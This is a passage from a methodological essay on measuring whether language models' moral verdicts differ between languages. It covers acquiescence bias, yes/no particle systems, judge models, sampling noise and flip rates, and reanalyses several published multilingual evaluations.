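People answering surveys tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the same tendency in five models that newer ones have since replaced. He used nine tasks on legal texts, seven in English and one each in German and Polish, and phrased each question five ways. In one example, the neutral version asked whether a contract clause was "Valid" or "Void". The other four asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree that this clause is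 valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

In English, changing the neutral question to a plain yes/no question raised the number of replies equivalent to "void" by 31% to 203%. For four of the five models, "no" replies to the "disagree" question also outnumbered "void" replies to the neutral question. Braun concluded that the models prefer "no" in English whatever it means, and he found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

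The "disagree" question does not support this conclusion. A "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so the proper comparison is with the neutral "valid" replies. All five models said "no" less often than that. A more direct test is to combine the "agree" and "disagree" questions. A model with settled opinions and no preference for either word should say "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so half its replies should be "yes". Braun's published counts give these shares of "yes":

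| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 48% | 64% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 67% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 50% | 66% |

Four of the five models leaned towards "yes" in English, so the counts don't show a general preference for "no". Those four may have misread the double negative rather than preferred the word "yes". The rise in "void" replies could also reflect a preference for the first option, which would have inflated the baseline because "valid" always came first in the neutral question. The columns don't isolate an effect of language, because each language had different tasks. Better evidence for a "no" preference on moral questions comes from FAR-6 and from some of the models in Huang's study.

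### Option order and language

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, varied order much more thoroughly. They used 24 items from the European Values Study, in eight of the many languages for which the survey has human translations. They presented each item's five options, which mostly ranged from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", in all 120 possible orders, labelled them with letters or numbers, and ended the prompt in three slightly different ways. Across the eight languages, this gave 5,760 prompts per item. They tested over thirty models on ten of the items, then tested the seven most consistent on all 24. Even the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer on only 59% of prompts, on average, or 77% when they merged the degrees of agreement and disagreement.

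They then calculated how much knowing the language or the order reduces uncertainty about the answer, a quantity called mutual information. With three possible answers (agree, neutral, disagree), the maximum is 1.58 bits. Language accounted for 0.19 to 0.35 bits, depending on the model, and order for 0.21 to 0.26. The choice between letters and numbers accounted for less than 0.02.

Labat and colleagues adjusted these figures because there are 120 orders but only eight languages, and after the adjustment language was more informative than order for every model. But the adjustment lowers the figure for any factor with many levels, so it may understate how informative order is. Without it, order was more informative than language for four of the seven models, though the raw figures overstate order because each order has only 48 answers. It seems safest to conclude that reordering five options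 mattered about as much in these models as changing the language. Order can't explain the language differences Labat and colleagues found, because they used every order in every language, but it could easily explain such differences in a test that used one order per language.

The effect of language also depended on the question. All seven models rejected giving men priority for scarce jobs in all eight languages. Their answers varied more between languages on whether people need a job to develop their talents and whether children have a duty to care for sick parents. Survey researchers had already used these translations with people, so crude errors are unlikely. But each language had only one translation, and Labat and colleagues tested no paraphrases. They also took each answer from the probabilities of the first token, which do not always match what a model writes when it answers freely.

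### When "yes" means "no"

Suppose neither an English speaker nor a Japanese speaker objects to what Anna did. The English speaker answers "Don't you oppose it?" with "No, I don't." The Japanese speaker answers the equivalent question, 反対しないんですか (*hantai shinai n desu ka*), with "yes" instead: はい、反対しません, literally "Yes, I do not oppose it."

Linguists call the English system polarity-based, because the particle matches the sentence that follows it, so "no" goes with "I don't". In a truth-based system such as the Japanese one, "yes" confirms the negative statement in the question. *On truth and polarity in negation processing* cites a count of 44 truth-based languages and 49 that are not. German and French have a third particle, *doch* and *si*, for contradicting a negative. Claus, Meijer and colleagues (2017), in *Response Particles*, give the German example "Raucht Bill nicht?" ("Does Bill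 not smoke?"), where both *ja* and *nein* can mean that he doesn't, and *doch* means that he does. Applied to the question "Do you not oppose what Anna did?", the four systems look roughly like this:

| Language | "I do not oppose it" | "I do oppose it" |
|---|---|---|
| English | no (sometimes yes) | yes (sometimes no) |
| Japanese | はい (*hai*, "yes") | いいえ (*iie*, "no") |
| German | *nein* or *ja* | *doch* |
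| French | *non* | *si* |

Real speakers are less consistent. In the same linguists' experiments, reported in *Puzzling response particles* (2017), most German speakers preferred *ja* for agreeing with a negative assertion, but some preferred *nein*. In *Is Mandarin Chinese a Truth-Based Language?* (2016), Li, González-Fuente and colleagues had eight Mandarin speakers contradict negative statements and questions. The speakers used the expected "no" in only 52% of replies. In the rest, they omitted the particle and stated or explained the facts, so an instruction to begin with "yes" or "no" requires a word that many people would leave out.

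Language models are just as inconsistent. Huang and colleagues asked for a full sentence that began with "yes" or "no", then checked whether the opening word followed the polarity-based rule, in which "yes" affirms the term that the question names. The percentages below show how often it did, averaged over eight models. The forms are English equivalents, and each row also includes the opposite keying and related terms.

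| Form of the question | English | French | German | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 99 | 97 | 97 | 96 | 80 | 77 |
| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 97 | 91 | 58 | 21 | not tested | 41 |
| "Do you not oppose it?" | 22 | 78 | 59 | 47 | 42 | 42 |

A single rule for each language would therefore fail, because in English changing the form of the question lowers the percentage from 99 to 22. The models also differ. For 反対しないんですか, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen mostly used "yes" to mean "I oppose it", while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 luna and Mistral mostly used it to mean "I do not oppose it".

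This alone can create a large gap. Suppose a model judges 70% of acts wrong in both English and Chinese, and an evaluator asks "Wasn't it wrong?" and reads every "yes" as "wrong". If the percentages in the table apply equally to both verdicts, the English score is 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.03, or about 69%. The Chinese score is 0.70 × 0.21 + 0.30 × 0.79, or about 38%. Adding "Wasn't it right?" doesn't help, because the evaluator misreads the Chinese replies to that question at the same rate.

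### How much the form of the question matters

Apart from this case, the choice of format mattered fairly little in FAR-6. Huang and colleagues compared a model's scores on the same stories under different question forms and answer formats. Scores from free sentences and lettered propositions had a median correlation of 0.92. When models answered with letters, scores from "wrong?" and "wrong or right?" correlated at 0.96. All correlations were at least 0.90, except those that used the opening "yes" or "no" after a negative question.

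For that exception, scores based on the opening word and scores based on the whole sentence of the same replies correlated at only 0.67, compared with 0.99 after a plain question. The opening word and the full sentence gave different answers in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. The whole-sentence scores after negative questions still correlated at 0.94 with scores from free replies to the same stories, so the negative question had changed the use of "yes" and "no" but mostly not the judgement.

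Two formats can give different results even when their scores correlate at 0.92. Much of that correlation arises because every model condemns theft and excuses harmless oddities. When Huang and colleagues removed what the models had in common, the correlation between free sentences and letters fell to 0.49. Average scores from yes/no answers and from letters also typically differed by about five points. An evaluator should therefore use the same format in every language, even if models follow one format's instructions better in English and another's in Chinese.

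### Who reads the reply

A simple program can read a one-letter answer, but sentences are harder to read correctly. Huang and colleagues first used a rule that looked for verdict words at the beginning of the reply. Such a rule works in English but could have reversed many Japanese verdicts. For example, it recorded 反対しません ("I do not oppose it") as "oppose" because it matched 反対 and missed the negation at the end. After they corrected this and similar errors, the rate at which the rule's verdict disagreed with the whole sentence on plain Japanese questions fell from 12.5% to 1.2%.

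The alternative is a judge model, a language model that reads each reply and reports the verdict in it. It should identify what the reply asserts and ignore its own opinion of the story. Huang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 with four categories: the reply asserts the proposition, asserts its opposite, takes both sides or sets conditions, or takes no position. Native readers labelled 400 replies, 100 each in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and agreed with the judge on 95.5%. They never reversed a verdict. In all 18 disagreements, the judge had chosen the third category. Typically the reply took a side and then added a reservation, and the readers labelled it by the side it took.

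A random sample like this contains few of the replies that are hardest to read. Huang and colleagues had three stronger judges re-examine replies whose opening word conflicted with the first judge's reading of the sentence. The stronger judges upheld that reading in 93% to 96% of cases after negative questions, but in only 48% to 49% after plain questions, so about half of that 3.3% disagreement after plain questions was probably the first judge's mistake. This affects fewer than two replies in a hundred, but an evaluator who used the first judge to overrule the opening word in these cases would be wrong about half the time. The first judge, the three stronger judges and three of the eight models under test were all Claude models, so the stronger judges could share the first judge's errors. Nobody checked the Korean or French labels by hand.

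Results were more favourable in Huang's English study, which had models state in their own words what they would do in each dilemma. Judges from two model families read the replies. They agreed on 99.3% of them, and never assigned opposite verdicts when both found a verdict. His question may have made agreement easier, because "I would tell him" is simpler to classify than a nuanced opinion about what somebody else did.

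### Replies that give no verdict

Models may refuse, say that it depends, or condemn an act and then partly excuse it. In FAR-6, 99% of letter and yes/no answers gave a usable verdict, but only 85% of free-sentence answers did. Huang and colleagues left the undecided replies out of the scores, which is common but sometimes causes problems.

Suppose the model leans towards "wrong" in 70 of 100 replies in both languages. In English it says so plainly, and the score is 70%. In Chinese, 25 of those 70 replies add a reservation such as "though she meant well", and the judge counts them as taking both sides. The evaluator discards these 25, leaving 45 "wrong" replies out of 75, or 60%. The ten-point gap comes entirely from the more cautious style in Chinese and the strict judge. Discarding replies can also hide a real difference if the model declines to discuss the acts on which its answers would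 have differed between languages.

The evaluator should therefore report undecided replies as a result for each language, separating refusals from hedges. The evaluator can also recalculate the score twice, counting every undecided reply first as "not wrong" and then as "wrong". In this example, the Chinese score could lie between 45% and 70%. Since that range includes the English score, the test has not established a difference. Adding a category for "wrong, with reservations" would settle most of the undecided cases.

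A forced choice removes most undecided replies by making the model give verdicts it might not otherwise have given. This is acceptable if the claim is about forced choices, but it is also useful to know if a model hedges often in Chinese and rarely in English.

Refusals can also remove whole scenarios from a comparison. Some providers' models refused two of Huang's dilemmas, both veterinary, so he analysed those separately and compared all models on the other 18. A multilingual test can also analyse separately a scenario that the model refuses in only one language, provided the evaluator lists what was dropped from the main comparison. Refusals can affect the judging too, as when the safety filter on one of Huang and colleagues' checking models blocked 60 of the replies they sent it.

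### A recommended question set

The following questions are enough for most comparisons between languages. Writers in each language should work from the shared specification and avoid negative questions.

| Purpose | Question | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | "Was what Anna did wrong?" and "Was what Anna did acceptable?" | One letter, for "What Anna did was wrong" or "What Anna did was acceptable" |
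| Second pair of terms | "Do you oppose what Anna did?" and "Do you support what Anna did?" | One letter, for "I oppose what Anna did" or "I support what Anna did" |
| Check on the letters | The two questions from the first row | One free sentence |

We include the second pair because the choice of terms affects scores more than one might expect. In FAR-6, the median correlation between story scores was 0.82 when only the pair of terms changed, with the same model and language, and 0.72 when the model changed and the terms stayed the same. A result that appears only with "wrong" may be due to the word itself.

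In each language, both questions in a pair should appear equally often, and so should both orders of the options. The letters should also swap meanings from scenario to scenario. This need not require more calls. In the design with three translation pipelines, five wordings and two runs, one of the two calls for each wording can use "wrong" and the other "acceptable". Some wordings can use "oppose" and "support" instead, as long as the same wordings do so in both languages.

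Asking both questions about 100 of the 300 renderings, and requesting a free sentence in reply, adds 200 calls per language to the original 3,000. Native speakers can read all 200 replies, so this check doesn't need a judge model.

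## Repeating the runs

In the question set above, the two calls for each wording use different terms, "wrong" in one and "acceptable" in the other. This saves money, but the evaluator never sends the same prompt twice. If the model condemns Anna in one reply and excuses her in the other, the change of term may be responsible, or the model might have changed its verdict anyway. The evaluator has to repeat some prompts word for word to find out how often the verdict changes when the prompt stays the same.

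### Why identical prompts get different replies

Most of the variation comes from sampling. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before it converts them into probabilities. If y_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

e^(y_i/T) / Σ_j e^(y_j/T)

When only two tokens have a realistic chance, sampling at temperature T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model answers "wrong" 60% of the time and "acceptable" 40% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, and the share of "wrong" replies rises to 69%. The share is 88% at temperature 0.2 and 100% at temperature 0.

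Lowering the temperature reduces noise but also changes the judgement score. If a model calls an act wrong in 55% of English replies and 45% of Chinese replies at temperature 1, the scores at temperature 0 will be 100% and 0%. If the shares at temperature 1 were 95% and 55%, both scores would become 100%, and a forty-point difference would disappear. An evaluator who wants to know what people are told in each language should run the test at the temperature those people get.

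Replies can also vary at temperature 0. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from an AI company, attributes the changing order mainly to how servers batch requests. A server handles requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the additions. The reply to a prompt can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The post also shows that a common explanation, that the many parts of a graphics processor work at once and finish unpredictably, is mostly wrong. Repeating the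 same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor gave exactly the same result each time.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of this fix took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

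In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed. On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 points between its best and worst runs. GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times to 99.6% of questions about whether a path returns to its starting point, but to only 50% of college mathematics questions. These models are now old, and the figures are weak evidence about moral verdicts. Longer replies were also less stable, which is more useful to know because current models often write a great deal of reasoning before they give a verdict.

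The amount of reasoning can also differ between languages. Li and colleagues found that models' Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long as their English reasoning, measured in characters. This is partly because each Chinese character carries more meaning, but run-to-run noise could still differ between the two languages, so an evaluator should measure it in both.

### What the evaluator can control

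Some reasoning models don't let the user choose a temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), a study of software testing, reports this for GPT-5. With such a model, the evaluator can only repeat the prompt and measure how much the replies vary. However, the evaluator can often adjust the amount of reasoning. For their FAR-6 prompts, Huang and colleagues turned reasoning off for the three Claude models, GPT-6 luna and Qwen, set it to low for GPT-6.1 sol, and left Gemini and Mistral on their default settings. They sensibly treat these settings as part of what they measured, since the same model's replies may vary more between runs when it reasons at length.

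Evaluators have more control when they run an open model on their own hardware, because they can set the temperature and random seed and use calculations whose results don't depend on batch size. This makes a result exactly reproducible, but the model's verdict may still be finely balanced.

With a hosted model, the order of the calls matters too. If an evaluator sends all the English prompts in the morning and all the Chinese ones at night, a change in server load or an unannounced update to the model could look like an effect of language. Mixing the languages at random prevents this, as long as every prompt goes to the same version of the model through the same provider. In their Google Translate replication, Li and colleagues had to split one model, Ernie, between providers because of rate limits. They ran one of its four language combinations on their own server and the other three through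 an online service, so any effect of the change of server would appear in only one combination.

The evaluator should also spread repeats over time, because calls sent within the same minute may share conditions and agree more than calls sent further apart. Some evaluation software saves replies and returns the saved copy when a prompt is repeated. Unless the evaluator turns this off, the model will seem to have no noise.

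### How many verdicts flip by chance

If the model calls an act wrong with probability p, the variance of a single run is p(1 − p), and two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), the formula that gave 46% for Anna's act. Even at p = 0.9, when the model calls the act wrong nine times out of ten, 18% of pairs of runs will disagree.

Now suppose the probability is p in English and q in Chinese. One English run and one Chinese run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The average of the two within-language rates is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (p − q)². With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the rates are:

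| Pair of runs | Calculation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| English and English | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 18% |
| Chinese and Chinese | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 42% |
| Average within a language | (18% + 42%) / 2 | 30% |
| English and Chinese | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 | 34% |

The model is 20 points harsher in English, but changing the language adds only four points to the flip rate. Reporting that "34% of verdicts changed with the language" would therefore be misleading, because most of those changes are run-to-run noise. The flip rate between languages is hard to interpret without the flip rate between repeated runs in each language.

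Over a set of scenarios, the excess is the average of (p − q)². In the running example, the run variance of 0.08 produces a flip rate of 16% within each language. With one translation per language, the rate between languages would be 23.5%. Of the extra 7.5 points, the ten-point gap in average scores contributes only one point (0.1² = 0.01). Another 4.5 come from acts that the model judges relatively more harshly in one language than in the other, and two come from translation errors in particular scenarios. The flip rate is therefore a poor way to detect a general shift in harshness.

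The result holds for two possible verdicts and independent runs. With more than two verdicts, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between the two languages' probabilities for each verdict.

### Reading published flip rates

Li and colleagues tested nine models in every combination of languages and report that, depending on the model, 13.2% to 36.5% of verdicts differed between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions. Each verdict comes from a single run at temperature 0, and they state that random variation between runs does not apply. If the replies were deterministic, every changed verdict would reflect a true difference in how the model responded to the two prompts, although some would be near-ties that any small change could have reversed. But these models wrote out their reasoning first, and Li and colleagues used hosted services for at least some of them, so the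 replies may well have varied between runs.

They also resampled the stories to calculate 95% intervals, which were about 3.6 points wide on average, and concluded that the differences between models' flip rates were not sampling noise. The intervals show that the rates would be similar with other stories of the same kind, but not how much of each rate comes from the language. A model that condemned every story with probability 0.9 in both languages would have a flip rate of about 18% over all 1,895 stories, with an interval 3.5 points wide. Claude's combined rate was 17.7%, with an interval of the same width.

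Average scores provide a partial check. If the average changes between languages, the excess flip rate is at least the square of that change. The table gives this minimum for three of the published results, ignoring sampling error.

| Model and stories | Flip rate | Change in blame, English to Chinese | Smallest part of the flip rate that language must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie, Reddit | 36.5% | −24.0 points | 5.8 points |
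| GLM, Chinese | 13.2% | −9.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Claude, Reddit | 15.6% | +2.1 points | under 0.1 points |

Ernie was clearly more lenient in the Chinese condition. The published figures for Claude fit almost any explanation, from pure noise to many real changes in opposite directions.

About 23% of Nemotron's verdicts on the Reddit stories flipped whether the language changed in the story, the reasoning or both. Li and colleagues interpret this kind of result as evidence that the same stories are sensitive to both languages. That may be right, but noise alone would produce the same result, since two runs on a finely balanced story disagree equally often whatever the evaluator changes between them.

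Running every story a second time in the all-English and all-Chinese conditions would largely show how much of the difference between languages is noise. For the 847 Reddit stories, that means 1,694 more calls per model. If 10% of verdicts flipped within a language, the estimate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. If Claude flipped 15% of its verdicts within each language, its 15.6% rate between languages would be almost entirely noise. If it flipped only 3% within each, the remaining 12.6 points would correspond to a typical shift of about 35 points per story (the square root of 0.126), in one direction or the other.

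If every second run matched the first, run-to-run noise could not explain the flips, but near-ties still could. The evaluator would then need a different baseline, such as the flip rate between two Chinese translations of the same stories, also at temperature 0.

FAR-6 does include repeats. Over three runs, 2.5% of identical free-sentence prompts produced a split verdict under plain questions and 4.0% did under negative questions. Like van Nuenen and Sachdeva's noise figure, these are split rates, not flip rates. With two possible verdicts, a split over three runs is always two against one, so two of the three possible pairs disagree, and multiplying by two thirds gives flip rates of about 1.7% and 2.7%. The conversion matters when comparing studies because split rates rise with the number of runs. An act with p = 0.9 produces a split 27% of the time over three runs and 65% over ten.

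A rate of 1.7% is low, and other tests may find more noise for three reasons. Huang and colleagues counted only prompts where all three replies gave a clear verdict, so they left out a prompt if a model answered "wrong" twice and "it depends" once. Most of the models answered without reasoning. And more than half of the full set is clear violations or plainly acceptable acts, on which verdicts rarely change between runs, so the rate for contested acts is probably higher.

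The judge model also adds some noise. When Huang and colleagues had it classify two sets of 300 replies a second time, it gave the same classification to 96.3% of one set and 97.7% of the other. Most of the changes involved replies that took no clear side, but one verdict in the first set (0.3%) and three in the second (1%) reversed completely. Those replies answered negative questions, which are harder to read, so the rate for plain questions may be lower. Even so, the judge could account for a noticeable part of a flip rate as low as 1.7% or 2.7%. Evaluators who use a judge should have it classify some replies twice, to separate its inconsistency from that of the model under test.

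In FAR-6, wording affected scores more than repetition did. Changing which of the two opposite terms a question named moved the averaged score by at least half the scale in 8% of comparisons between free-sentence answers and 27% of those between letter answers.

### Choosing the number of runs

The right number of runs depends on whether the claim is about an average or about one scenario. The table shows the standard error that run noise alone adds to the gap between two languages. The figures use the running example's average variance of 0.08 and a 65% chance that the model condemns Anna.

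| Replies per scenario in each language | Average over 100 scenarios | Anna's scenario alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 67 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 48 points |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 30 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 21 points |
| 30 | 0.7 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 7 points |

A few replies per scenario are enough to estimate the average, and the full variance formula shows that spreading them over several translations and wordings is better than repeating one prompt. The software-testing study has a similar pattern. Over three runs of GPT-5 on 43 requirements, the overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

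A claim about Anna alone needs far more runs. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 60 runs in each language. A difference between 65% and 55% needs about 370. A small number of unanimous replies can also be misleading. A model that condemns an act in all ten runs could still excuse it up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. Researchers who present one striking scenario where the verdict changed should therefore report how many times they ran it and whether they picked it because the verdict changed.

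A small pilot can estimate the noise. The evaluator runs all 100 scenarios twice in each language, with identical prompts, and counts the disagreements. If 14 English pairs and 18 Chinese pairs disagree, the average flip rate is 16%, and half of that, 0.08, is the run variance. With only 200 pairs, the true flip rate could lie between about 11% and 21%. The estimate is accurate enough for planning, because in the design with three translation pipelines and five wordings, doubling the run variance would raise the standard error only from 3.6 points to 3.7. Two runs of many scenarios estimate the average noise better than many runs of a few, because scenarios differ so much.

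If x of R replies say "wrong", (x/R)(1 − x/R) underestimates the variance on average, by half with two runs and by a third with three. Multiplying by R/(R − 1) corrects this. Noise can also make the model's verdicts appear to differ between languages when they don't. If the model condemns Anna 65% of the time in both languages and the evaluator uses five runs in each, the two observed shares will typically differ by about 30 points. Averaging the squares of such gaps over scenarios therefore overstates how much the model's verdicts depend on language, unless the evaluator subtracts the part due to noise.

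The pilot also shows which scenarios need more runs. The evaluator should apply the same rule in both languages, for example adding 20 runs in each if any pilot reply differed from the others. Adding runs until a difference becomes significant will produce false differences. The evaluator should also average the replies for each scenario before averaging over scenarios, so that extra runs don't give a scenario more weight.

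### Reading the probability directly

Some services report the probability the model gave each token. If the model answers with a single letter and no reasoning, the evaluator can read the probability of the letter for "What Anna did was wrong" from one call. If that letter has a probability of 0.52 and the opposite letter 0.28, with the remainder on irrelevant tokens, the share for "wrong" is 0.52/0.80, or 65%. This replaces hundreds of repeats and also shows near-ties that temperature 0 would hide.

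The method fails when the model reasons before answering. Suppose that in 65% of runs the model writes an argument about honesty and then condemns Anna, and in 35% it writes an argument about kindness and then excuses her. Because the argument largely determines the verdict, the probability of "wrong" is 0.99 after the first argument and 0.01 after the second. A single call would show only one of these numbers and suggest near-certainty. The evaluator has to sample many complete replies to estimate the 65%. The same applies when the model answers in a free sentence, because the first few words may already determine the verdict.

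### Thirty runs of one translation

Repeating the runs can make a translation error look more like a difference in values. Suppose a model has the same values in both languages, but the translator's mild verbs lower the Chinese average by three points. With one run of each of the 100 scenarios, the standard error from run noise is four points, so a three-point gap could easily be noise. With 30 runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the same gap looks highly significant, at about four times the standard error, although the evaluator has learned nothing more about the translation.

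Research on chatbots' personalities faces the same difficulty. Amidei, Ferreira De Sá and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*, gave GPT-4o a version of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire in several languages. They found weak but statistically significant differences, and concluded that some came from the change of language rather than from translation. However many times they ran the questionnaire, they could not separate these two causes without a second translation of its items.

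## Separating the language of the scenario from the language of the reasoning

Even with a perfect Chinese translation of Anna's story and enough runs to average out the noise, an evaluator who finds that the model condemns her less often in Chinese can't tell why, because moving a test into Chinese changes more than the scenario. The instructions and question are also in Chinese, the model may reason in Chinese before answering, and it replies in Chinese. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, found that translating 847 Reddit dilemmas changed the verdicts of five models, but that kind of comparison can't show which of these changes was responsible.

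Even in an all-Chinese test, a model may also reason in another language. According to *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026), open reasoning models mostly reason in English whatever the language of the prompt, and return to the prompt's language only for the final response. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight languages and found that for two of the larger models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the language of the reasoning differed from that of the answer in over 90% of cases. Two of the 13 models in Li and colleagues' later study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to, so their "all-Chinese" scores don't show what happens when a model reasons in Chinese.

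### The two-by-two design

The later study crosses the language of the story with the language of the reasoning. For Ernie, a Chinese model, the percentages of Reddit narrators it blamed were:

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9 | 33.7 |
| Chinese story | 57.4 | 30.9 |

Let Y(s, r) be the percentage blamed when the story is in language s and the reasoning in language r. Li and colleagues define two effects for each model:

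input effect = ½ × ( |Y(CN, EN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(EN, CN)| )

reasoning effect = ½ × ( |Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)| )

The input effect compares cells within a column, and the reasoning effect compares cells within a row. For Ernie, the input effect is (2.5 + 2.8)/2, or 2.65 points, and the reasoning effect is (21.2 + 26.5)/2, or 23.85 points. Comparing only an all-English test with an all-Chinese one would have shown the 24-point gap, but not that almost all of it came with the change in reasoning language.

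In the top row, the model reads the same English story in both cells, so an error in the Chinese translation can't explain the 21-point fall. But with only one translation, the input effect still mixes the effect of language with translation error.

Models can still introduce translation errors as they reason. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models reasoning in English about questions in other languages sometimes mistranslated them. Similarly, a model reasoning in Chinese about the English version of Anna's story has to find a Chinese word for "deceives". If it writes 隐瞒 ("keeps from"), it may then judge the milder act. Where the reasoning is visible, the evaluator can check which verb the model used.

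Li and colleagues kept the question and answer format the same in all four conditions and changed only the instruction about language. This isolates the effect of the reasoning language better than translating the whole prompt would, but "Y" always meant that the narrator acted wrongly. If reasoning in Chinese strengthens a preference for the letter "N", the model will look more lenient. About 68% of the verdicts that changed with the reasoning language went from "Y" to "N", which could reflect either a letter preference or greater leniency. Reversing the letters in half the prompts would help to distinguish the two.

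### The published averages and the rates behind them

Averaged over nine models, the reasoning effect was about twice the input effect on both sets of stories. Applying the formulas to the blame rates in the study's appendix gives different figures:

| Stories | Figures | Input effect | Reasoning effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Published | 3.46 | 7.16 |
| Reddit | Recomputed from the rates | 7.18 | 11.30 |
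| Reddit, Google Translate version | Published | 3.35 | 7.79 |
| Chinese | Published | 3.34 | 6.88 |
| Chinese | Recomputed from the rates | 2.04 | 6.18 |

The reasoning effect is larger in every row, so the direction of the finding holds. But the recomputed ratios are 1.6 for the Reddit stories and 3.0 for the Chinese ones, so the two sets no longer agree closely. The order of the calculation may explain part of the discrepancy. Averaging each model's two changes before dropping the sign gives an input effect of 3.5 and a reasoning effect of 7.0 for the Reddit stories, close to the published figures. For the Chinese stories it gives 1.6 and 6.2, but the published input effect is twice as large. Li and colleagues have released their data and code, so a reviewer could trace the difference.

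Dropping the signs also makes chance differences add up instead of cancelling. If the run variance is 0.08, as in the running example, a model with no language effect would still show an average effect of about 1.1 points over 847 stories. That is too small to explain the main result, and it inflates both effects equally. But in a test of 100 scenarios with one run each, the same formula would give 3.2 points for such a model, nearly as much as the published input effect.

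Evaluators should therefore keep the signs of the effects. Each model's signed effects also add up exactly to its gap between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions. In the published rates, reasoning in Chinese lowered blame by an average of 6.1 points on the Reddit stories and 4.3 on the Chinese set. Presenting the stories in Chinese lowered blame by 1.1 points on the Reddit set and raised it by 1.0 on the Chinese set. This agrees with the study's regression analysis, which found a consistent effect of reasoning language and no significant effect of story language. However, excluding Ernie shrinks the 6.1-point reduction to 3.9 points.

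Changing only the story's language flipped at least as many verdicts as changing only the reasoning language. On the Reddit stories, the averages were 18.3% for the story's language and 17.8% for the reasoning language. On the Chinese stories, they were 16.1% and 13.1%. Changing the story's language flipped verdicts in both directions, so the effects on average harshness mostly cancelled. Translation errors that make some narrators look better and others worse would produce this pattern, and so would run-to-run noise. The claim that reasoning language matters twice as much therefore applies to average harshness, not to the number of verdicts that change.

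Li and colleagues also estimate that about half of the unstable Reddit stories flip under either change alone. They infer this from the gap between the flip rate when both languages change and the higher rate that two independent causes would produce. Nemotron scored 80% on this measure, but a model that ignored language and flipped 23% of its verdicts by chance would score 77%.

### When the combination matters

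Grok's rates on the Reddit stories have a different shape from Ernie's:

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 34.4 | 53.6 |
| Chinese story | 48.4 | 28.8 |

Grok blamed the narrator in 31.6% of cases on average when the story and the reasoning were in the same language, and in 51.0% when they were in different languages. Reasoning in Chinese rather than English raised blame by 19 points for English stories and lowered it by 20 for Chinese ones. This is a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Because the opposite changes largely cancel, the average signed effects are small (−5.4 points for story language and −0.2 for reasoning language). A test of only the matched conditions would have found a gap of just 5.6 points.

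The formulas with absolute values give 19.4 points for both effects, which makes Grok look highly sensitive to each language separately. The two values are equal because both mismatched rates lie above both matched ones, and the formulas always give the same answer in that case. GPT-OSS and GLM show the same pattern on the Reddit stories, where each effect is 12.35 points for GPT-OSS and 10.0 for GLM. Evaluators should report the difference between matched and mismatched conditions as a third quantity, alongside the two signed effects.

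Grok's interaction may not be real. It doesn't appear in the Chinese stories. Li and colleagues also report elsewhere in the appendix that changing only the reasoning language flipped 12.0% of Grok's Reddit verdicts. A rate can't move by 19 points if only 12% of the verdicts change, unless the unusable replies were spread very unevenly between conditions.

### What else the instruction may have changed

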